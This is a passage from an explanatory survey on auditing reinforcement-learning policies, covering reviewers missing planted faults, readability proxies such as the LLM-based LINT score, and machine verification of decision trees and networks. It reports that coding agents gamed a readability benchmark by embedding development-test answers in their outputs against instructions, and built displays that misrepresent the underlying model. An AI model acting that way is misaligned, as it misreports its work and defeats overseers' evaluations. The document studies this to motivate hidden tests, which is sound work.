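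In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent, and planted faults in some of its code. The code was correct, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or visibly failed them. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced a result that would reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

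The silent defects resemble the Pong agent's fault of following its opponent's paddle, which did not affect its ordinary score. Dissanayake and colleagues show that a reviewer can run many checks and still miss the one that matters, so a log of an auditor's activity would be poor evidence that the audit worked.

### How far the results apply to policies

A policy could be easier to judge than the STL formulas, because it chooses an action in each state, whereas the formulas were constraints on trajectories. A formula permits every trajectory that satisfies it, but a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces only one from a given start, and a reader can replay it. In practice, agents start in many different states and meet random events, so the reader still has many trajectories to consider.

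A policy can also be harder to judge than a specification, because its rules leave out the consequences of each action. The Mountain Car formula includes the condition that the car stays clear of the wall, but a reader given the rule "push in the direction of travel" would also need the task's equations to find out whether the car ever hits the wall. Neither STL experiment tested rules of this kind, so the 45% and 65% figures are not estimates of how well people would audit a tree or a program.

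Another objection is that participants learned the notation and the task in one session, while a professional auditor might have years of practice. Siu and colleagues cite research by Vinter on computer scientists who read specifications in Z, another formal language. Years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Hurley and colleagues add that the teaching method used with their path-drawing groups usually shows strong effects over a semester or more. Long training may well help, but nobody in these experiments had practised finding faults in specifications for long enough to show how much.

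The stakes were also low. Participants earned a little more for each right answer, and approving a losing plan hurt no one. People who would be responsible for an accident might check more carefully, but extra effort helps only if it goes into looking for failures. In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, the path-drawing groups spent about twice as long as the readers and did not do significantly better.

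These objections limit what can be predicted from the percentages, but they aren't evidence that auditors can find faults by reading. Anyone who claims this for a particular kind of policy still needs to test it.

### A test with planted faults

A direct test would give reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty policies and count how many faults they find. It could work as follows:

1. Start with policies that behave acceptably in extensive tests, and make a faulty copy of some of them with one small change. In a Pong program, this could mean replacing the ball's height with the opponent's. In a racing program, it could mean raising the target speed on one rarely used branch.
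2. Check by simulation, or by machine proof where possible, that each change causes harm in some permitted situation. Keep only faults that do not noticeably lower the ordinary score, since anyone could find the others without reading.
3. Recruit the people who would approve such agents, and train them as they would be trained for the job. Do not tell them how many policies are faulty, and show each person only one version of each policy.
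4. Give one group the rules, a second group the simulator without the rules, and a third group both, with the same time limit for all.
5. Ask each reviewer to approve or reject the policy, state their confidence, and describe a situation in which any fault would cause harm. Count a fault as found only if the description is right.

Comparing the first two groups shows whether reading the rules reveals faults that the same time spent on testing would miss. The description in the last step separates real discoveries from lucky rejections, such as those based on a path that the specification did not allow.

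The results should include the share of faults that reviewers catch and the share of sound policies that they reject, because a single accuracy figure can hide a poor review. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 policies are faulty, and that reviewers catch 40% of the faulty ones and reject 20% of the sound ones. These are invented rates, chosen to show the calculation:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
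| Policies reviewed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Passed | 60 | 720 | 780 |

Of the 780 policies that pass, 60 are faulty:

```
chance of a fault after a pass = 60 / (60 + 720) = 7.7%
```

A policy had a 10% chance of being unsafe before the review, and passing lowers that chance by only 2.3 percentage points, to 7.7%. A rejection is not very informative either, because 180 of the 220 rejected policies are safe. The reviewers judged 76% of the 1,000 policies correctly, whereas someone who approved every policy would be right 90% of the time but would not catch any unsafe ones.

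To reduce the chance that an approved policy has a fault to 1%, reviewers who still rejected 20% of sound policies would have to catch about 93% of faults. Adding a second reviewer would reduce the chance only to 5.9% if both had to approve a policy and their mistakes were independent, and together they would reject 324 of the 900 sound policies. If both tended to miss the same faults, the second review would help even less.

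The share of faulty policies in the experiment can be higher than 10%. The test then needs fewer judgements in total, because only judgements of faulty policies can be used to measure the share of faults reviewers catch. The team can then redo the calculation with the share of faulty policies it expects in practice. But reviewers who meet a fault in every second policy may look harder than those who rarely see one, so the test should also include a run in which faults are rare. Measuring a catch rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 92 independent judgements of faulty policies. Ten reviewers with ten faulty policies each would provide 100, but judgements by the same person or about the same policy are not fully independent, so the real margin would be somewhat wider.

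## Scoring readability without human subjects

Measuring reviewers' catch rate with planted faults takes nearly a hundred judgements, so researchers can't run that test on every policy that a search or distillation produces. They use proxy metrics to compare policies on that scale.

### Counting nodes, lines and rules

Researchers usually score a decision tree's readability by counting its nodes. The count is a poor measure of the work needed to explain one action, because a balanced tree as large as VIPER's 769-node Pong tree would need only eight or nine tests to choose an action. It also counts every test the same, although one node of an oblique tree can contain a weighted sum of 20 features.

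Programs raise similar problems. Bashir and colleagues compared several structural counts and found none that worked across languages. They included three ordinary C programs and three that do the same jobs but won a contest for obfuscated code. The ordinary programs have 11 to 18 lines and the contest winners have 4 to 9, so a line count would rank the contest winners as more readable. No participants rated these programs, but few people would dispute that the contest winners are harder to read. Among the Karel programs, FourCorners and Seeder have the same number of lines, loops and conditions at the same levels of nesting, yet readers rated FourCorners significantly higher.

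Some researchers score readability by the average number of conditions that the agent checks per decision. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses this measure, called average decision path length, to compare NUDGE's logic rules with the rules of a new system called NEXUS. In Seaquest, NUDGE has 16 rules and makes 23.56 checks per decision. One version of NEXUS has two rules and makes 2.5 checks, and another has four rules and makes 3.

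NEXUS needs so few checks because its rules only choose between skills, and neural networks carry the skills out. The paper states that its counts exclude these networks. An auditor could quickly work out which skill the agent will choose, but not which way the submarine will then move. The paper also argues that three checks fit easily within human working memory. Fitting within working memory may be necessary for understanding, but it is not sufficient, since a quarter of readers chose the wrong video for a five-line Karel program.

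An average can also hide the branches that matter most in an audit. If 990 of 1,000 decisions need one check and 10 emergencies need 30 checks each, the average is 1.29 checks per decision. An auditor should therefore also ask for the length of the longest path and of each path that ends in a dangerous action.

### Time per action and size in bytes

Counts of nodes, rules and weights have no common unit, so they cannot show whether a tree is more readable than a small network. Kohler and colleagues use two measurements that apply to any form of policy. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

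Timing policies as researchers normally store them would be unfair. A network usually runs on software that does many multiplications at once, while a tree may run on a different library, so the times would partly reflect differences between the libraries. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy by rewriting it as plain Python that performs one operation at a time and contains all the policy's numbers. The Mountain Car policy with nine visible numbers is unfolded, unlike the version that calls "predict".

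Counting the operations in some possible Mountain Car policies shows why both measurements are needed:

| Policy | Operations to choose one action | Numbers in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one test | 1 | 1 |
| Linear formula | 14 | 9 |
| Full tree with ten levels of tests | 10 | 1,023 |
| Network with two layers of 4 units | 82 | 47 |
| Network with two layers of 64 units | 8,962 | 4,547 |

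The ten-level tree needs about an eighth as many operations (multiplications, additions and comparisons) as the small network, but it contains more than 20 times as many numbers, all of them thresholds. Someone who wants to explain one action would prefer the tree. The network might be preferable for reading the whole policy, although its numbers are harder to interpret.

Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. They distilled expert networks into about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, for tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari games. Trees did best on time, but networks could do better on size.

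They also compared these measurements with the reward each policy earned. On some tasks, the policies that scored as more readable on the proxies earned more reward. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, the copied trees also scored slightly higher than the network on Mountain Car. One possible reason is that a small policy cannot reproduce all of the expert's odd mistakes.

No form gave the best combination of reward and readability on every task, so a team has little reason to settle on trees or formulas before trying several forms. It could distil the expert into each form, discard every policy that another beats on reward, time and size, and choose from the rest.

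On some tasks, no acceptable policy may remain. Some of these policies solved Pong, but none solved Seaquest. All of them were distilled from an expert, so a search that doesn't depend on copying an expert might still find a readable policy for Seaquest.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a computer took to verify properties of the policies. Networks that scored better on the proxies took less time to verify. This is plausible because the verification software has fewer units to consider in a smaller network. However, they timed verification only for networks, so their results do not show that a tree with a good score is faster to verify than a network with a poor one.

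#### How well the measurements match human effort

The experiment involved no new human participants. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of older user studies, but those studies tested classifiers, which sort examples into categories. A person checks a classifier one case at a time, whereas a policy's actions affect the states that follow. The two measurements can also rank a tree and a network in opposite orders, and when they do, they cannot both match the same human ranking.

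A computer takes about as long to multiply −30.830 by 0.013 as to check whether 0.013 is above zero. Most people can do the comparison instantly but need paper for the multiplication. Time per action therefore probably understates how much easier people find a simple test than a weighted sum.

Size in bytes includes things that hardly affect understanding. Writing a weight as −30.83017349 instead of −30.830 makes the file larger but the formula no harder to follow. Renaming "velocity" to "v" makes the file smaller but the program less clear.

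### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir and colleagues take a different approach with the LINT score, short for "LLM-based interpretability". They assume that a program is readable if someone can describe its behaviour in ordinary language well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Language models do both jobs:

1. The "explainer" receives the program, an account of the task and the rules of the programming language. It describes the agent's behaviour without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
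2. The "verifier" checks that the description keeps to these limits. If it doesn't, the explainer writes another.
3. The "reconstructor" receives the description and the rules of the language, but not the original program, and writes a new program.
4. Ordinary software compares the two programs' behaviour. One measure is the share of states in which they choose the same action, and another is the difference in the rewards they earn.
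5. The process runs five times, and the average is the score.

All three language models are copies of GPT-4. In their first paper on LINT, Bashir and colleagues used the best score from five rebuilt versions of each program instead of the average, so a program could get a perfect score even if four of the five versions failed.

For example, in one attempt at the Maze program for Karel, the explainer wrote that the robot turns right whenever the path to the right is clear, otherwise turns left until the path ahead is clear, and stops at a marker. The reconstructor wrote a program with different loops and conditions but identical behaviour, so the attempt scored 1. Maze averaged only 0.63 over repeated attempts, so one successful description is weak evidence that a model can explain the program reliably.

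The LINT score depends entirely on how the rebuilt program behaves. Kohler and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a perplexity score, which would measure how unlikely a text is under a language model.

Without the limits on the description, the explainer could pass on the program itself. For example, it could list every weight of a neural network, and the reconstructor could copy the network even if neither the description nor the program was understandable. Even with the limits, some of the program's structure still reaches the reconstructor. For MicroRTS, the explainer is told to describe commands in nested loops as having the highest priority, and the reconstructor is told to put the highest-priority commands in the innermost loops. This helps the reconstructor recover the nesting, whether or not the description would help a person predict the agent.

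### Testing LINT against padding and readers

Bashir and colleagues first tested LINT by adding code that does nothing. A useful score should fall as the padding grows, and it did. The table gives the average share of actions that matched:

| Language | Original | Shorter padding | Longer padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| Karel | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |

In Karel, adding two or three lines of padding cut the score by almost half. But a simple line count would also pass this test, because padding makes a program longer.

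The obfuscated C programs are a better test because they are shorter than the ordinary ones, yet GPT-4 rebuilt none of the ten obfuscated programs and all ten ordinary ones. The ordinary programs solve textbook problems, such as computing factorials, and the printed example has a function called "subsets". GPT-4 could probably have written some of them from the name of the task, so its perfect score may partly reflect familiar problems and helpful names.

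Bashir and colleagues then compared LINT with the answers from their user studies, in which people rated programs and matched them to videos. They also asked GPT-4 directly for a readability score between 0 and 1. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation:

| Compared with | LINT | Asking GPT-4 directly |
|---|---|---|
| Karel ratings | 0.447 | 0.02 |
| Karel video answers | 0.204 | −0.03 |
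| MicroRTS ratings | 0.278 | −0.16 |
| MicroRTS video answers | 0.126 | −0.07 |

All four correlations for LINT are statistically significant. The correlations with the video answers are weaker, but those answers matter more to an auditor because they test what readers understood rather than how clear they found the program.

These figures make LINT look worse than it is, because they compare one score per program with each person's answer, and people who read the same program can answer differently. The best possible score for a whole program would be the share of its readers who chose the right video, and even that would have a correlation with individual answers of only about 0.31 for Karel and 0.15 for MicroRTS. LINT's correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 are a fairly large part of those maximums.

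However, counting lines does about as well as LINT. The published averages give a correlation between line count and correct video answers of −0.25 for Karel and −0.13 for MicroRTS, meaning that people understood longer programs less often. Line counts also put the five Karel programs in the right order of difficulty, apart from a tie between FourCorners and Seeder. LINT scored TopOff slightly above those two, although TopOff had the fewest correct video answers.

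People judged only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs, so luck could explain either metric's success. For similar programs in one language, an auditor might as well start by counting lines. LINT is more useful where layout makes the line count misleading, as in the obfuscated C programs.

GPT-4 was unreliable when asked directly to rate readability. It scored both padded MicroRTS programs higher than the originals, with one score rising from 0.39 to 0.64. It also gave Maze the lowest score of the five Karel programs, although readers rated Maze second highest. Teams should therefore put little weight on a chatbot's answer when they ask it whether a policy is readable.

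#### What a low or high LINT score can miss

FourCorners, Seeder and TopOff scored between 0.01 and 0.05. Karel has five actions, so choosing them at random would match the original about 20% of the time. The rebuilt programs must have done worse than random guessing for some other reason, such as stopping early or failing to run. The reconstructor's instructions contain repeated warnings about spaces and brackets, which suggests that GPT-4 had trouble writing valid Karel code. A low score may therefore reflect this trouble rather than an unreadable program. More than half of the readers chose the right video for FourCorners and Seeder.

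A description can get a high LINT score even if it leaves out a fault in the policy. Suppose the explainer is given the Pong tree that followed the opponent's paddle, and writes that the agent follows the ball. The reconstructor would write a program that does follow the ball. In ordinary games the two programs would choose the same action almost everywhere, so the score would be high. LINT compares the programs in states that the original reaches in its own runs, so an auditor would have to add unusual states, such as an opponent that stops moving, to expose the difference.

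### When the score becomes a target

A metric that works for comparing finished policies can stop working when an algorithm optimizes for it. If the target is time per action, a huge table that lists an action for every possible state does very well because the program only looks up one entry, but nobody could read the table. Adding small size as a second target rules out the table but still rewards cryptic names and dense code.

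*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* simplifies a policy step by step, using readability proxies as targets. It keeps a change only if the new policy passes a non-inferiority test, a statistical check that the reward has not fallen by more than an agreed margin. If the margin applied only between successive versions, losses could accumulate, and ten changes that each lost 1% would leave about 90% of the original reward. The test also checks only performance, so a change that improves the proxy but confuses readers could still pass.

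Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a training target. The search might find programs that lead the explainer to violate its constraints and reproduce the code in disguised form, which would raise the score without making the programs clearer to people.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to improve both the accuracy and the readability score of models that predict a number from a table of data. GPT-4o was given only a model's printed description and answered questions about the model's behaviour, such as what it predicts for a given input. The readability score was the share of correct answers.

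The agents could use 43 of these tests during development, and Singh and colleagues kept another 157 hidden. Some models did well on the development tests but much worse on the hidden ones. The researchers found that these models' printed descriptions often contained answers to the development tests, although the agents' instructions prohibited this. The hidden tests exposed the problem, so anyone who optimises a score of this kind should keep some tests hidden.

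Singh and colleagues closely examined ten models that did well on the hidden tests, and eight had another weakness, a display designed separately from the prediction method. One printed a single straight-line slope for a feature but used a more complicated curve to make its predictions. GPT-4o could answer questions about the printed equation more easily, but the equation only approximated how the model made its predictions. If a policy had this kind of display, an auditor would again need to measure the display's fidelity to the policy.

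### Whether a language model can stand in for a reader

GPT-4 is now an old model, and replacing it with a stronger one would change what LINT measures. A stronger model might detect that neither "while" loop in TopOff ever starts, and so rebuild the program perfectly. TopOff's LINT score would rise, but the program would be no easier for people to read. If the model could rebuild every program, all of them would score close to 1 and LINT could no longer be used to compare them. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a model means assuming how much the reader knows and how long they think.

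When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the grader with two newer LLMs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.83 and 0.85. This suggests that their score does not depend much on which of these LLMs does the grading. It does not show that people would find the high-scoring models readable, and Singh and colleagues say this is unclear. They did not test human readers because their aim was to make models readable for AI agents.

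These tests separate kinds of understanding that LINT combines in one number. In one example, GPT-4o could use a printed equation to predict an output but could not work backwards to find an input that would produce a given output. Auditors often have to work backwards, for instance to find which states would make a car brake hard. A score for policies could include questions like this and report the results separately.

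A language model may also answer correctly without using the rules. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments in which a language model reads an explanation of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's answers. One classifier guesses a person's profession from a short biography. It was wrong in half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the true profession would match it 50% of the time.

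On several datasets, language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanation or example of its answers. They apparently made many of the same mistakes. Explanations usually did little to improve their predictions. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used words such as "professor" and "Ph.D.". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, across three medical professions.

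Hiding the names of the professions behind labels such as "Class_0" caused a different problem. An "explanation" that only revealed which profession each label stood for outscored every real explanation method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues tested only language models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models might use explanations better. They also did not test policies, but LINT could have the same weakness. The Karel explainer must end its description with the program's overall goal. If that goal is to climb stairs to a marker, a reconstructor could write its own solution and ignore the rest of the description. In a simple task, that solution might match the original in most states.

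Their recommendations are easy to adapt to policies. A team could give the reconstructor only the task's goal, then measure how much the full description raises the score. It could also choose more states in which the agent acts unexpectedly, use several language models, and include tasks that the models are unlikely to know.

The team also needs to compare a newer model with people before using its score in place of theirs. The nine programs from the user studies would be an easy place to start, because the human answers already exist. More than two thirds of readers chose the wrong video for TopOff, so if the new model scores it close to 1, the team will know that a high score doesn't mean most people can understand the program.

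## Proving properties of the rules by machine

A computer can find some faults in the rules without a human reader, by searching all the permitted states for one that breaks a stated requirement. It uses a solver, a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Test episodes cannot prove that no harmful state exists, because there may be one that nobody tried.

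A proof of this kind takes four steps:

1. State the property, such as "the vehicle never hits the wall".
2. Model the environment with equations that give the next state.
3. Encode the rules as constraints. Each path through a decision tree becomes a condition of the form "if these tests come out this way, the action is this one".
4. Ask the solver for a state that satisfies all the constraints and violates the property.

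If the solver finds a state that violates the property, the auditor has a counterexample to replay in a simulator. If no such state exists, the property holds in every state of the model.

### A rule that brakes too late

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at v metres per second and is d metres away. Once a second, its policy either holds the speed or brakes at 5 m/s²:

```
if d < 20: brake
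otherwise: hold speed
```

A one-step check tests a single decision, such as whether the vehicle ever holds its speed when it is less than 20 metres from the wall. A violation would need a distance both below 20 and not below 20, so the rule passes. But a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, exactly 20 metres from the wall, holds its speed for another second and is then 5 metres away. It needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so it crashes.

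The one-step check missed the crash because it did not include the vehicle's motion. These equations add it:

```
hold:   new v = v        new d = d − v
brake:  new v = v − 5    new d = d − v + 2.5
```

The second line applies from 5 m/s upwards. A slower vehicle stops within the second, after v²/10 metres.

With one copy of the equations for each second, the solver can look for a crash in any of those seconds. Such a proof is bounded, meaning it covers only a fixed number of steps. A vehicle that starts 100 metres away at 15 m/s crashes in the seventh second, so a six-step check would miss the crash.

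No policy can prevent a crash if the vehicle starts too close to stop, so a fair test starts the vehicle at least its stopping distance away, d ≥ v²/10. Even then, the 20-metre rule is safe only up to 10 m/s. In the worst case, the vehicle is exactly 20 metres away and holds its speed for a second, which leaves 20 − v metres. At 10 m/s that is 10 metres, just enough to stop, but at 11 m/s it is 9 metres and the vehicle needs 12.1.

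### Covering every future step

Proving that the harm never occurs at any future step requires an invariant, which is a condition that holds at every permitted start, that each step preserves, and that rules out the harm.

The condition d ≥ 0 rules out a crash, but the steps do not preserve it. A vehicle 5 metres away at 15 m/s satisfies it and crashes within a second. The stronger condition d ≥ v²/10 means that the vehicle can still stop. The 20-metre rule doesn't preserve this condition either, since a vehicle 22.5 metres away at 15 m/s holds its speed and is then only 7.5 metres away. The following rule does preserve it:

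```
if d < v²/10 + v: brake
otherwise: hold speed
```

The added v is the distance the vehicle covers if it holds its speed for one more second. The proof assumes that d ≥ v²/10 holds now and shows, for each action, that it still holds a second later:

```
Hold, when d ≥ v²/10 + v:
    new d = d − v  ≥  v²/10  =  (new v)²/10

Brake, when d < v²/10 + v:
    new d = d − v + 2.5  ≥  v²/10 − v + 2.5  =  (v − 5)²/10  =  (new v)²/10
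```

If the vehicle brakes from a speed v below 5 m/s, it stops after v²/10 metres, and the invariant guarantees that it has at least that much room. The rule is therefore always safe, although the proof covers only one step. From 40 metres at 15 m/s, for example, the vehicle holds its speed for one step and brakes for three, ending these steps 25, 12.5, 5 and 2.5 metres from the wall.

A solver can check an invariant by looking for a state that satisfies it but whose next state does not. If the solver finds one, the rule may still be safe, because the agent may never reach that state. The person doing the proof then has to find a better invariant.

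### The VIPER proofs of 2018

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees partly because they expected them to be easy to verify. They proved four properties of trees made with VIPER:

| Property | Tree | Time | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong: the paddle never misses the ball | 31 nodes | under 5 seconds | all |
| Cart-pole: the pole stays up | 3 nodes | 1.5 seconds | the first 10 |
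| Cart-pole: the system settles into balance | 3 nodes, with formulas for the actions | 3.9 seconds | all, from a small range of starts |
| Atari Pong: small changes in the state do not change the action | 769 nodes | under 2.9 seconds per state | 1 |

In simplified Pong, a missed ball never comes back. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the paddle cannot have missed it, and the same argument applies to its next trip. To check this condition, "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" encodes the decision tree and the game's equations and gives them to the Z3 solver.

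Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Besides trying a longer paddle, Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem states, and a new proof found no further failures. The original network did not fail in the same case, so the fault probably arose in the copying. They could not tell whether the network had other faults.

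The cart-pole proofs are narrower. The first covers ten steps and replaces the physics with a linear approximation. The second proves stability, meaning that the system returns to balance after a small disturbance. Bastani and colleagues used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the balance point, positive elsewhere and always falling as the system moves. Their proof covers starting states whose four numbers are all within 0.03 of zero. An earlier tree with a perfect score was not stable, and neither was the network it copied, because the reward required only that the pole stay up. They had to copy a different expert to get a stable tree.

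Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could check only single decisions in that game. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of states. To find how far a state can change before the action does, software looks for the nearest box with a different action. They compared this method with Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, which they ran on a network that plays the same game. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not produced an answer for the fifth after an hour.

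The tree's large advantage may partly reflect the software. Kohler and colleagues object that programs for verifying trees differ too much from those for verifying networks for their running times to be comparable.

### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

Complexity theory avoids this objection, because it concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, whatever the software. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied it to four questions about models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer:

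| Question | Decision tree | Linear formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features would have to change to change the answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do the values of certain features settle the answer, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles the answer? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the inputs that fit a partial description get a "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

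"Easy" here means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Suppose a policy uses 30 yes-or-no features to decide whether to brake, and an auditor wants to run a one-step safety check that it always brakes when "wall is near" is true. If the policy is a decision tree, software can visit every leaf that can be reached when a wall is near and check that its action is "brake". A tree of 769 nodes has at most 385 leaves to visit. If the policy is a neural network, trying every combination of the other 29 features would take about 537 million evaluations. Verification software can usually avoid trying them all, but no known shortcut works for every network.

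Finding the smallest set of features that settles an action, which would make a good short explanation, is hard even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues also found that neither trees nor linear formulas are better overall. They proved that the first question is easier to answer for shallow networks than for much deeper ones, under a standard kind of assumption and with limits on the size of the weights.

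Kohler and colleagues cite a paper by Barceló and colleagues for the claim that verification time grows exponentially with a network's parameters. The paper's results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be quick to check. They also measure difficulty relative to the model's size. If a tree needs millions of leaves to do what a small network does, an easy question about the tree can still take longer to answer than the same question about the network. Barceló and colleagues say their measure is not a definitive account of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human judgement.

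### Longer proofs for trees

The complexity results concern single decisions. Proofs about many steps are harder, including for trees. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees over many steps by following sets of states instead of single states. It starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state, splits the box along the tree's tests, and applies the equations of motion to each piece. It then draws a new box around each result and repeats the process.

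Suppose a vehicle with the 20-metre rule is moving at 8 to 10 m/s and is 18 to 25 metres from the wall. These ranges form a box, which the rule's test splits at 20 metres. From the nearer piece, the vehicle brakes and ends up 10.5 to 14.5 metres away at 3 to 5 m/s. From the farther piece, it holds its speed and ends up 10 to 17 metres away. The first new box includes a vehicle at 3 m/s and 10.5 metres, which is impossible because a vehicle that slow would be at least 12.5 metres away. The boxes are therefore slightly too large, so a crash inside one may be a false alarm, but if no box contains a crash, the policy is safe.

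König and colleagues first applied this to six cart-pole policies, three of them made with VIPER, that had each averaged at least 490 out of 500 points over 30 episodes. All six were provably safe for the ten steps that the 2018 proof covered. None was provably safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped after 27. The researchers found real failures in two of the VIPER trees, so the failed proofs were not all false alarms. One of those trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

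They then used the counterexamples for repair. Their software traces each failure back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there. A comparison method uses the same cycle of training and verification but trains only from ordinary starts:

| | Before | After, with counterexamples | After, without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proven safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
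| Cart-pole: average reward, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Continuous Mountain Car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The Mountain Car proof shows that the car reaches the flag within 200 steps from every starting position. Most runs achieved this even without counterexamples, so further training and keeping only versions that did better in verification accounted for much of the improvement.

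No cart-pole tree was provably safe for 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, the verifier ran out of memory, because the boxes multiply as the tree cuts them again at every step. A tree with eight leaves allows over a billion sequences of leaves in ten steps. Many of these never occur, and the software discards duplicate boxes, but the number of boxes still eventually grows too large. The extra proven steps also came with lower reward, possibly because the added training stopped at step 200 and the score counts 500 steps.

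Larger trees can be checked if the environment is simple. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* checks trees of about 1,800 tests for each drone in a team. Its software translates the trees for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. The drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and the model uses estimates of neighbouring drones' behaviour from sampled episodes, so the collision figure depends on how accurate those estimates are. In simulation, the original networks gave results within 0.6 percentage points of these, but that doesn't prove the networks meet the requirements.

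### Programs with loops

A decision tree always finishes after a limited number of tests, but a program can contain loops, and a proof about a loop usually needs an invariant for that loop. For example, to prove that a program correctly adds up the last ten sensor readings, one has to show that after each round of the loop the total equals the sum of the readings so far.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), which covers ordinary software rather than policies, calls finding such invariants notoriously difficult. In its system, a language model suggests an invariant and automatic tests search for counterexamples. For one program, the suggested invariant wrongly stated that a count was below the true number instead of equal to it, and the tests found a counterexample immediately. An invariant that passes the tests may still be wrong or too weak, so the system then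 attempts a formal proof. The same approach might work for a policy written by a language model, but the prover would also need equations for the environment.

### What current network verifiers can do

Network verifiers have improved since Reluplex, and their developers now compare them every year. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

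One leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that "brake" always scores higher than "hold" when a wall is near. If the limits on the "brake" score minus the "hold" score are −0.2 and 1.5, the property is neither proved nor disproved. The verifier then splits the region and calculates tighter limits for each part. If these are 0.1 to 1.5 and 0.05 to 0.9, the difference is always positive, so the property holds in the whole region.

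*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the verifier to prove the stability and safety of neural controllers. Such proofs can cover many steps if someone supplies a suitable function, such as a Lyapunov function. A control barrier function works much like an invariant, because the agent stays safe as long as the function does not fall below zero. For the vehicle, d − v²/10 would be a suitable barrier function.

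Few proofs so far cover many steps. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe one-step checks as the most mature and list only three methods that cover several steps, two of them with probabilistic guarantees. They also conclude that using a second network to learn the Lyapunov or barrier function moves the burden of verification without removing it, because that function must be verified too.

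The 2018 comparison between a tree and Reluplex is therefore poor evidence about trees and networks today. Trees still have a theoretical advantage for questions about a single step. The evidence is less clear over many steps, because verifying either kind of policy then takes a lot of computation, and König and colleagues compare their trees only with other trees. They mention two earlier Mountain Car proofs, one for trees and one for networks, that each covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions. A team choosing between a tree and a small network would have to try to prove the same property for both.

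### What people still have to decide

Someone has to choose which property to prove. When the vehicle is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the 20-metre rule stops it with its bumper touching the wall. This counts as safe because the property is d ≥ 0, but it would fail a property that required a metre of clearance. Kohler and colleagues used random queries in their experiment, and they say that designing a set of queries to cover every risk is an open problem. The people who choose a property can also misread it, as the experiments with temporal logic showed.

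The proof also depends on the environment model. If the distance sensor reads one metre too high, even the rule with the proven invariant can fail. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and is 36.5 metres from the wall. The sensor reads 37.5 metres, so the vehicle holds its speed for another second. It then brakes at every step but still hits the wall at about 3 m/s. The algebra is correct, but it assumes a perfect sensor. An engineer could include the error in the model and add a metre to the braking distance, but only after realising that the sensor could be wrong.

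Features from a camera are harder to include, because a proof about the rules does not cover the object detector's mistakes. In the drone experiment, the software rejected any test it could not calculate from the model's variables. This restriction keeps the proof consistent but limits the method to environments whose relevant details fit into such a model.

### Whether verified rules need to be readable

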